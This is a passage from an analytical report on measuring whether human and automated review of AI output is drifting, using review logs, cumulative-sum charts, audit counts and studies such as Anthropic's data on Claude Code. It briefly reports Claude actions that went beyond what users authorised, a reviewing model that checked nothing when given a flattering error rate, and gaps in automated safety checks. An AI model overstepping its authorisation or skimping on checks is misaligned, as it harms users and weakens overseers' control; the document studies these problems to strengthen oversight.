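Teams of AI agents make the overload worse, because the activity to be checked grows with the number of agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call the result "oversight saturation". Automation bias and approval fatigue set in, and can do so long before a failure gets past the checks.

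Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. They would track the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each item, along with how often reviewers escalate, override and catch planted errors. Like Leveson, they specify the response in advance. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

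They also suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues against reviewing everything equally, which allows output to grow until reviewers skim, queues stall or teams weaken the check. It cites research from 2025 in which targeted escalation improved the detection of real problems by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A company that sorts its changes this way lowers V, but it also newly assumes that the sorting sends the dangerous changes to a person. It should add that assumption to its list and check it.

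### Costs, gaps and thin evidence

An obvious objection to Leveson's method is the amount of work it takes. She documented the assumptions behind TCAS while helping to certify it and found the effort reasonable, though she admits that this is "not scientific proof". When she and colleagues applied an early version of the method to NASA's technical authority, they listed 250 risks. She points out that most of these needed no continual assessment, and that before the loss of Columbia the shuttle programme was already collecting 600 metrics a month, none of which helped to predict the loss. That is a fair reply for NASA, but a small firm with a dozen AI tools and no safety engineers would find the work harder to manage, especially if it had to revisit the analysis for every new model. It could monitor only a handful of assumptions about its most dangerous process, but it would then miss more.

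Even a thorough analysis includes only what somebody thought of. The payments company's table omits the assumption that the written requirements are correct, so a careful reviewer could approve a change that meets the requirements exactly and still charges customers twice. Leveson's answer is to investigate every serious incident that the indicators failed to predict, to find out why it wasn't covered. This improves the list, but only after the incident. Spare capacity gives some protection in the meantime, because reviewers with time to think can look into something odd that isn't on the list. Time is of little use if they lack the knowledge to recognise the error, which is a reason to monitor both.

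There is very little evidence that either approach predicts accidents. Researchers tried an extension of Leveson's hazard analysis at a drinking-water treatment plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Managers and staff thought 14 important enough to add to their safety system. So the method revealed signs that experienced people had missed and then found useful, but the trial did not show that any of them precedes an accident.

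Resilience engineering relies mostly on case studies of organisations that coped with a crisis or collapsed under it, and researchers who already know the outcome can easily find signs that seem to explain it. Cook and Rasmussen called for measures that could detect going solid but did not supply any. The grid is even harder to test. *Epilogue*, a book chapter on the method, rejects accident counts as a measure of resilience, arguing that resilience is something a system does. Hollnagel also holds that a resilient organisation is necessarily safe, a claim that is close to true by definition. Researchers could still compare organisations' ratings with their later accidents, and if poorly rated organisations fared no worse, the grid would have little value as a warning.

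The capacity constraint is easier to test, although Naito calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis. He suggests that institutions plot missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals against daily workload, and keep the workload below the point where errors start to rise. The payments company could do this with its own records if it can reliably find the errors its reviewers missed. Until it does, its 85% limit is a guess, because the queueing model gives a reason to expect long delays above that level but doesn't show when reviewers begin to miss errors.

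## The case for reading drift from records of human review

The payments company's tools already log when an AI agent submitted a change, who opened it, what that person wrote and when they approved it. Refineries and aircraft have recorded pressures and speeds continuously for decades, but the only record of a refinery technician's valve inspection is often a tick on a form, which doesn't show how careful the technician was. Some researchers therefore want organisations that rely on AI to track their human review week by week. The data accumulate as people work, so nobody has to fill in a checklist or schedule an audit.

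### Four measures from one month of logs

Suppose the payments company releases 400 AI-written changes in a month. People review 360 of them, approve 306 as they stand and correct the other 54 before release. Nobody reads the remaining 40. Of those, 34 are changes that company rules exempt from review, such as spelling corrections on web pages, but the other six should have been reviewed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
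|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Changes approved unchanged ÷ changes reviewed | 306 ÷ 360 = 85%, which leaves an override rate of 15% |
| Review time | Hours of active review ÷ changes reviewed | 270 ÷ 360 = 45 minutes |
| Unverified handoff rate | Changes released unchecked ÷ all changes released | 40 ÷ 400 = 10% |
| Workaround rate | Changes that skipped a required review ÷ changes that required one | 6 ÷ 366 = 1.6% |

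The sums are easy, but the results depend on which records are counted. If the company counted the 40 unread changes as approvals, its acceptance rate would rise whenever more changes skipped review, even if the reviewers were as strict as ever. Automated accounts cause a similar problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where bots produced about 38% of the review entries. The researchers identified the bots by their account names and by habits such as repeatedly posting the same template, and settled doubtful cases by hand.

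Review time is the hardest of these to get from logs, because most tools record when somebody commented or approved, not how long they spent reading. The time between opening a change and approving it may include breaks. The payments company could count only the minutes in which a reviewer scrolls or types, and stop the clock after five idle minutes, although this would miss time spent thinking about a difficult line. It should also allow for the size of the change. At the company in the study, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so a reviewer who spent the same time on each one would have spent 43% less time per line.

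The company needs a written rule to compare with the log so that it can tell which of the 40 unread changes were workarounds and which were permitted handoffs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies keep a list of what their AI systems may do at each level of human approval, including no approval.

### Telling a slow decline from a bad week

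Review measures go up and down for ordinary reasons, such as holidays and deadlines. Managers who react to every dip will waste a lot of time, but they may miss a slow decline if they wait for a dramatic week. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum chart in 1954 for industrial inspection. It adds up small shortfalls and signals a decline when the total is too large to put down to chance.

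The company first chooses a baseline period in which it has good reason to think that review was sound. From this it takes the average, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the weekly figure normally varies. If xₜ is the figure for week t, the running sum is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (μ − xₜ)/σ − k)

The sum starts at zero and cannot go below it. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up, and people usually set it at half the shift they want to detect, measured in standard deviations. The chart signals an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. When a rise is the bad sign, as with unverified handoffs, xₜ and μ swap places.

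Suppose the payments company tracks the share of changes on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment. The baseline is 40%, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, k is 0.5 and h is 4.

| Week | Share with a comment | Added to the sum | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 37% | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 38% | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 35% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 36% | +0.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 34% | +0.7 | 1.5 |
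| 7 | 35% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 33% | +0.9 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 35% | +0.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 34% | +0.7 | 4.1 (alarm) |

No single week looks alarming. The lowest figure, 33%, is less than one and a half standard deviations below the baseline, and a rule that required a drop of three standard deviations, to 25%, would not have triggered an alert in any week.

With these settings, a team whose reviewing has not changed will set off a false alarm about once every 336 weeks, or six and a half years. That is tolerable for one team, but an organisation with 200 teams would get about 31 false alarms a year on this measure alone. Raising h to 5 would cut them to about 11, but the chart would then take about ten weeks on average, instead of about eight, to detect a fall of one standard deviation. These figures assume that each week varies independently of the last. In practice, busy weeks often follow one another,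 so real charts will give more false alarms unless the organisation allows for this.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose the share of changes with a comment falls by half a point every week, with no random variation. With a fixed baseline of 40%, the alarm comes in week 14, when the share is 33%. If software recalculates the baseline each week from the previous 12 weeks, as many dashboards do, the alarm comes in week 35, when the share is 22.5%. If the share fell by only a third of a point a week, the chart with the recalculated baseline would never give an alarm. This is a statistical form of the normalisation of deviance, because last month's lower share becomes the standard for this month.

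A fixed baseline will sometimes need resetting, for instance when the company adopts a new model or exempts a class of changes from review. Someone outside the team being measured should approve the reset and record the reason. Otherwise the team could clear any alarm by claiming that circumstances have changed.

### What happened at one software company

The study by He and colleagues is the best example of this kind of measurement, because it covers a long period, starts before most of the developers used AI, and separates human review from automated review. It examines an unnamed company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the pull requests they merged each month within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

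The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The pull requests also got larger, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, roughly doubling the load per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues also distinguished substantive reviews, in which a person wrote a comment, from silent approvals, in which nobody wrote anything. The share with a substantive review fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share with a silent approval stayed at around 50%. The median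 reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but gave about twice as many silent approvals as before.

These percentages understate the change because volume grew so much. If the 89% figure held in early 2025, the number of pull requests that a person reviewed more than doubled by the end, so reviewers were working harder. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

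Automated review replaced much of the human review. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%, and passed the share that humans reviewed within months of the announcement.

Delays were harder to interpret. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours to go from first commit (the first saved piece of code) to merging. This figure fell in early 2026 because more pull requests were merged without substantive human review. Among those that did receive such a review, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. A manager who saw only the overall figure might have wrongly concluded that the reviewers had caught up.

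A cumulative-sum chart would easily have detected a shift of this size. The company averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so chance alone would move the substantive share by little more than half a point in a typical month, but it fell by about 18 points. The company's official measure of progress, merged pull requests, showed the success but not this decline.

### An early warning or a harmless change?

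Reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of pull requests over the period, and a developer's own share of reverts did not rise after they adopted AI. He and colleagues also found that developers opened more bug fixes in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored pull request than after merging other pull requests, but new features increased by about as much. This suggests the developers were busier in general rather than fixing bad code.

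Someone worried about drift would read the review record as an early warning. The share of code that gets a written comment from a person has halved, and Rasmussen expected this kind of decline to have no visible effect while other protections hold. Reverts are a lagging indicator, and counting them misses pull requests that will fail only under rare conditions or that make the code harder to repair next year.

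The company may also have lost no safety. AI reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch, the code may have become more reliable, and some of the lost comments may have been about style. The records don't fit the simple explanation that reviewers were approving AI code without scrutiny. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more human comments. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the decline came from a management decision and had little to do with tired or inattentive reviewers.

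He and colleagues do not choose between these readings. They found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss incidents and maintainability, and they could not rule out harm. A growing number of pull requests can dilute the share that are reverts, and changes with the AI label may tend to be safer ones. The review figures describe one company over time, with no comparison group to show what would have happened without AI. That company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

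The study gives good evidence that logs can detect a change in review early, but almost none on whether that change brought the company closer to an accident. He and colleagues still recommend acting on such figures. They want companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside output targets, decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and track which code people no longer read.

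### Measuring the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. They write about AI companies that use AI for their own research, but the idea applies more widely. If the payments company's reviewers spend 300 hours a month on review all year, their logs will look steady. But if the AI moves from web-page text to refund calculations during that year, the work needs more oversight and the gap widens.

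Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, several of which would supplement ordinary review logs. For one, software would classify what researchers do on their screens and measure how much time they spend reviewing AI output. This would show whether they use the time AI saves them for oversight or for producing more, but not how hard they were thinking. Staff may also reasonably object to being watched. A survey attached to the approval of major decisions would record how far AI shaped each one and what oversight it received.

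The most useful proposal for the puzzle in the software company's records is what they call oversight effectiveness retrospectives. A company would take a random sample of AI outputs, record what kind of review each one had, and then track the defects that turned up, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If unread changes turned out to have no more serious defects than similar changes that people had read closely, the early-warning reading would lose much of its force. The comparison has to be between similar changes, because a sensible company sends its riskiest work to its most careful reviewers. Chan and colleagues rate this as the most demanding of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. A company would have to define what counts as a defect and keep track of which parts of an output the AI produced. Later checks may also miss some defects. (They also suggest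 testing whether oversight catches an AI system that has instructions to sabotage the work.)

None of these metrics comes with a threshold. Chan and colleagues track changes in the need for oversight but deliberately don't set its proper level, because people disagree about how much cost and delay to accept for more safety. Each company therefore has to decide for itself when the gap is too wide.

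### What the AI companies have published

OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in 2026 on how often people intervene while an AI agent is working. These interventions are similar to overrides, but they happen before the output is finished. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded, and calls its measurements preliminary.

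Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's own staff as well as its customers. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per staff session with its coding agent, Claude Code, fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic later reported that staff had been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less often for a year, and treated this as evidence that the code works.

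Customers' records are harder to interpret. New users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so the drop in approvals alone does not show that oversight weakened. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". It opposes rules that would make people approve every action. The company acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, so the figures do not prove that they watch more closely.

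Anthropic gave a much less flattering explanation for another set of approvals. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Anthropic took the 97% as a sign that users approve out of habit, and a study with planted dangerous commands supported that view. But Anthropic was also announcing a product that replaces those approvals with an automated check, so it had a reason to stress how poor they were.

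Anthropic interprets fewer corrections in one case as a sign that the AI has improved, and few refusals in another as a sign that people are paying less attention. Both explanations may well be right. Deciding which one applies in a given case requires evidence from outside the log, such as task success or a test with a known answer. An organisation that collects only acceptance rates won't have that evidence. Neither company has said what level of intervention would be too low.

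### Official guidance without numbers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not set a measure for it. As Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Article 14 requires the provider of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent people. The duty concerning automation bias therefore falls on the provider, although the bias arises in the organisation using the system, where workload and management also affect it. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the bias is hard to prove in a particular case, because for many decisions nobody knows what the right answer would have been.

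The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a discussion paper from its data-protection supervisor, recommends regular outside audits of how far reviewers depend on a system's output. It cites an audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, that found officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The supervisor questions whether the officers were exercising their own judgement, but accepts that the figure may also reflect justified trust. One remedy the paper suggests is for reviewers to write down their own judgement before they see the system's. This would also let the organisation count how often the output changed their minds. The paper calls for standard metrics, because none exist yet, and for reviewers to have enough time, though it doesn't say how much.

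In its guidance on AI and data protection, Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes analysing how often and why reviewers accept or reject AI output as a key part of monitoring. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they genuinely assessed it, the law may treat the decisions as fully automated. The guidance does not specify what rate of agreement counts as routine. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to define, assess and document their human oversight. It also leaves the choice of measures to them.

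Banks have the longest experience with overrides. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to record when staff ignore, alter or reverse a model's output, find out why, and track how those decisions turn out. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, suggest that the model needs more work.

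Tracking how overrides turn out deserves wider use. If a loan officer approves borrowers whom the model would have refused, the bank eventually learns whether they repaid, and so whether the officer's judgement added anything. However, the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The method is also more informative about the model than about the reviewers. A bank whose staff had stopped reading the model's output would have very few overrides to analyse, and could take that as a sign that the model was working well.

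The 2026 revision of the US guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI. A bank can find detailed official advice on overrides of a credit-scoring model, but that advice does not cover an AI agent that reads the applicant's documents and drafts the recommendation.

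## The case that less human review need not mean less safety

The team with 1,000 AI outputs a week had 20 wrong ones, and its reviewers caught 18. Two errors escaped, and later tests and repairs could absorb ten, so the margin was eight. Suppose a better model makes only two errors a week and the team stops reviewing. Two errors still escape, so the margin is still eight, although every measure of human review has dropped to zero. If the number of errors then doubles, four escape, the same as if errors had doubled with the old model and reviewers had still caught 90% of them.

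On this view, the safety margin belongs to the whole system, and human review is only one way to maintain it. Engineers who review work that no longer needs review have less time for more dangerous changes. Revert rates stayed flat at the company He and colleagues studied, as one would expect if this view is right, although reverts are too crude a measure to prove it.

### When review pays for itself

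Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, r the chance that it is still wrong after review, c the cost of the review and L the loss from an escaped error. Accepting the output unread costs pL on average, and reviewing it first costs c + rL. Review is therefore worth doing when

(p − r)L > c

Human review is worthwhile only when the expected cost of the errors it removes exceeds the cost of the review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for AI that reads figures from financial documents, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of output.

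At the payments company, 2% of changes contain a serious error. A full review takes 45 minutes and catches 90% of these errors, so it lowers the chance of one getting through by 1.8 percentage points, from 2% to 0.2%. The review is worthwhile if an error that gets through would do more harm than losing 45 ÷ 0.018 = 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours, of staff time. Charging thousands of customers twice would do far more harm than that, and a misspelt heading far less. If the AI made a tenth as many serious errors, the threshold would rise to about 417 hours. Reviewing the payment code might still be worthwhile, but the company could reasonably stop reviewing a lot of other work.

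The time it takes to check work matters as much as the error rate. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, distinguishes work that is much quicker to check than to produce, such as copying fields from a form, from work where checking takes nearly as long as deciding. AI can save money on the first kind even if people check everything. Full review of the second kind uses up the saving, so a firm is under most pressure to cut review where errors are hardest to see.

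Reviewers can also have good reasons to check less even when the AI has not improved. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose reviewers share one queue of work. As the queue grows, an hour spent on one draft delays everything behind it, which in effect raises c. The best response is to let more low- and medium-risk drafts through unread and to spend less time on the rest. Some of the missed errors later become repair work for the same people. The company's safety margin shrinks even though each reviewer is behaving sensibly. The model is purely mathematical, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real offices.

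### How much less checking a better AI deserves

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, worked out how long a sensible reviewer should spend on each output. Suppose an error that is present takes t minutes to find on average, and that the chance of still having missed it after x minutes is e^(−x/t). An error costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it escapes. The reviewer should carry on until another minute of checking saves only a minute of expected later cost, which happens when

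p × e^(−x/t) = t/(c − R)

The left-hand side is the share of outputs that still contain an error when the reviewer stops. The right-hand side, q, does not depend on how good the AI is. Checking isn't worthwhile when the error rate is below q, so q is also the error rate a company can tolerate in work that nobody reviews. With Lijo's example values of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 if it is missed, q is about 0.85%.

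The best review lasts about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and less than one minute if it is wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, about 0.85% of outputs still contain an error after review. A well-run team should therefore spend much less time on review when its AI improves, and an alarm based on review time would go off even though the share of outputs with errors had not risen.

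Now suppose the AI is still wrong 10% of the time, but the reviewer believes the rate is 1%. The reviewer again spends less than a minute, but this time about 8.5% of outputs go out with an error. The review logs would look the same. Lijo calculates that this mistaken trust saves the reviewer about 12 minutes per output but leads to a net loss of about 33 minutes once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Distrusting the AI by the same factor of ten wastes only about seven minutes. The exact figures depend on the assumed search curve, but too much trust makes work faster and worse under any curve.

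Lijo tested that result with language models, not people, as the reviewers. A Claude model reviewed 40 short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the model looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding a warning that the stated rate was unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

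The experiment tested one model, whose instructions stated the costs of checking, and Lijo does not apply the result to people. The result is still relevant to companies that hand review over to AI, because a flattering claim about the drafting model could lead the reviewing model to stop checking the drafts.

### How many clean audits it takes to skip review

Nobody knows the AI's true error rate in advance, so a company has to estimate it by auditing. If the true rate were q, the chance of finding no errors in n audits would be (1 − q)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than q, that chance has to be 5% or less, which requires

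n ≥ ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

With q at 0.85%, that means 352 audited drafts with no errors. Lijo stresses that the drafts must come from the kind of work in question, since a good benchmark score is no substitute.

The rule can justify dropping review. At the stakes Lijo set for his experiment, about 67 clean audits would have been enough, and the AI that drafted the briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison, pairing that AI with a reviewer cost more than twice as much as having a different Claude model write the briefs alone, and the reviewer corrected nothing.

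The rule is much harder to satisfy where errors do more damage. If an escaped error loses the payments company 5,000 minutes, a 45-minute review that catches 90% of errors stops saving time once the error rate falls to 1%. The company needs about 300 clean audits to show that the rate is that low, which is less than a month's work. If the error loses it 50,000 minutes, the tolerable rate is 0.1%, and the company needs about 3,000 clean audits, which means auditing every change for seven and a half months. One error along the way would raise the total to about 4,700. The count should also start again with each new model, and few companies keep the same model for that long. Under this rule, a company could stop reviewing minor changes quite quickly but might never be able to stop reviewing the payment code.

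### Watching an agent without approving every step

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code gives this view some support. Experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted Claude more often. Claude also stopped by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. A count of approvals would miss both safeguards.

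But the interruption rate is an imprecise measure of supervision. Claude classified only 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% as the user stopping Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The experienced users may also have been more trusting than others from the start. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, so they were less involved where the work was harder to judge. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. In other fields, checking work may take as much expertise as producing it.

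In August 2026 Anthropic compared the harm done under manual approval with the harm done under its automated check, which blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Unrequested harm of severity 7 or above appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the automated check.

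These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how many sessions it flagged under each system. If, for example, each system handled 100,000 sessions, and Anthropic flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automated ones, the percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under the automated check. Users also chose which system to use, and may have chosen differently for risky work. A model scored the sessions, and if it misses the same kinds of harm as the automated check, it will miss the harms that the check let through. Anthropic did not report how often human graders agreed with the scores, and it was using the results to promote its own product.

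The human review in the comparison was also weak. By June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had set up rules that let Claude run almost any command without asking, so a lot of the "manual approval" involved little reading. The automated check did much better than people in Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but points out that the check still missed some of the planted commands.

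Anthropic's earlier account of the check, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is less favourable. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic called the change "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It has since strengthened the check, but in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The evidence therefore supports replacing approvals that people give out of habit, but not replacing careful review.

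### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of errors, and a company adds a second AI reviewer that also misses 20%. Only 4% of errors get past both if the reviewers fail independently, but 20% still get through if they miss the same ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when the model that writes code and the model that reviews it come from the same family, they miss nearly the same errors because they share training data and design. Without a written specification, the reviewer can only check the code against itself, so it cannot tell when the code does the wrong thing.

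A person who misses 70% of errors can still be a better second reviewer than another copy of the same AI. If the person's misses are unrelated to the AI's, adding that person to one AI reviewer cuts the share of errors that gets through from 20% to 14%. Vendors usually compare people and automated checks on detection rates alone, which leaves out this benefit.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of AI reviews on 30 pieces of AI-written work containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the work caught 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a leading model from another developer caught 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

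Even a varied group of reviewers can all miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had made each of the seven errors that every system missed by removing something from the paper. Such omissions are a risk for the payments company, since a change that lacks a check for duplicate payments could charge customers twice. Litvak did not test whether human reviewers would have noticed the omissions, and did not count false alarms.

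### Skill as a hidden part of the margin

The team that stopped reviewing is safe only while its model makes two mistakes a week. Suppose the next model makes 20 again and the team has to bring review back. If the reviewers still catch 90% of errors, two escape. If their detection rate has fallen to 40% for lack of practice, 12 escape, which is more than later tests and repairs can handle. Under the old model, two errors a week would have escaped in either case, so counting them would not have revealed the decline in the reviewers' skill.

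Mitchell and colleagues warn about this loss of practice. They also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies use people's approvals to improve their models, so if tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, the models may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The clinics then used the AI in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least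 one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

Such a large fall in three months is worrying, but this was a before-and-after study of existing records, and something else may have caused it. Poland suspended its screening programme just as the second period began. The clinics used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, so they carried out nearly twice as many examinations. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

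A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, although some of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase.

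The timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once people work alone again. That would reassure a company with time to retrain its reviewers, but it would not help much when an AI system fails suddenly, because staff would have been relying on it until then, like the Polish doctors. Both studies measured how well doctors find growths unaided, which is only an indirect guide to how well people check AI output.

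### What to measure when people review less

A company that cuts human review on these grounds can't use its review logs to show that it was right. It needs an estimate of the error rate in work that has passed every check, including work that no person read. The payments company could have engineers audit a random 100 of its 400 monthly changes, without telling them which changes a person had already reviewed. This would take 75 hours a month, a quarter of the time full review takes. If the audits found no errors for three months, the company could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. It would need 30 months without errors to be equally confident that the rate was below 0.1%, so it would probably have to keep full review for the payment code.

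The audits should also record which errors each automated checker missed. If the AI reviewer and the automated tests keep missing errors in the same changes, the company has fewer safeguards than it thinks. The company should also measure how quickly it can undo a bad release, because fast recovery reduces the loss from each error that gets through, and therefore the need for review. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone, but Anthropic's February study estimated that these made up only 0.8% of agents' actions. A company has the strongest reason to keep requiring human approval for these irreversible actions.

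Skill needs a separate test. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. The payments company could do this every quarter and record the share of errors its engineers find without AI and the number of hours of full review it could restore within a week. If either figure falls, the safety margin has shrunk, even if the audits find no problems.

The old measures are still useful as a prompt to look for evidence. If review time halves after 300 clean audits of low-risk changes, the company has a good explanation for the fall. But if the queue is growing and nobody has audited anything since the model last changed, managers should treat the same fall as a warning until an audit shows otherwise.

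## The case that warnings are explained away or turned into targets

Measuring a shrinking safety margin helps only if somebody acts on the measurement, and sceptics doubt that many organisations would. They think a drifting organisation usually has the relevant information already but its people see it as normal, so better measures would give them more to explain away. If managers reward a good figure, staff may also learn to produce it with as little effort as possible, which would make it a poor measure of safety.

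### Why damaged seals looked acceptable

In her 1996 book on Challenger, Diane Vaughan asked why engineers who knew that hot gas was damaging the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets kept agreeing to launch. She found that they had analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and sent their conclusions up through NASA's formal reviews, with little sign of recklessness or rule-breaking. She attributed their confidence partly to the form the warnings took.

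Some warnings were mixed, because flights with no damage followed a flight with a damaged seal, suggesting that the problem was under control. Others were weak. After an unusually cold launch in January 1985, engineers found a severe gas leak. One of them suspected that the cold had caused it, but he had little data, and such weather seemed unlikely to return to Florida soon. As the year went on, damage became routine. Engineers expected it and had a standard way of analysing it, so another damaged seal no longer stood out.

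Warnings about AI review could take the same forms. At the payments company, one serious error might get past review one week and none in the next three. A reviewer who feels she no longer understands the code has only that feeling to report. And if two serious errors get past review every month and later tests catch both, people will come to see two a month as normal.

Dekker explains why drift can look like success to the people involved. At Alaska Airlines, anyone who objected to extending the greasing interval again would have had to argue against a practice that saved money and had a clean record.

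Both accounts start from a known disaster, so they could be accused of hindsight bias. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) describes this bias as the belief, after an accident, that people watching the system beforehand should have thought the accident very likely. Vaughan guarded against it by reconstructing the decisions in order, from documents written at the time. Her method addresses what the engineers could have known but not the choice of case, since many organisations tolerate anomalies for years without a disaster that would lead a sociologist to study them. Dekker's "drift" is open to the same objection, although he has long warned against judging decisions by their outcome. If the tail part had held, the longer greasing interval might have been seen as good management.

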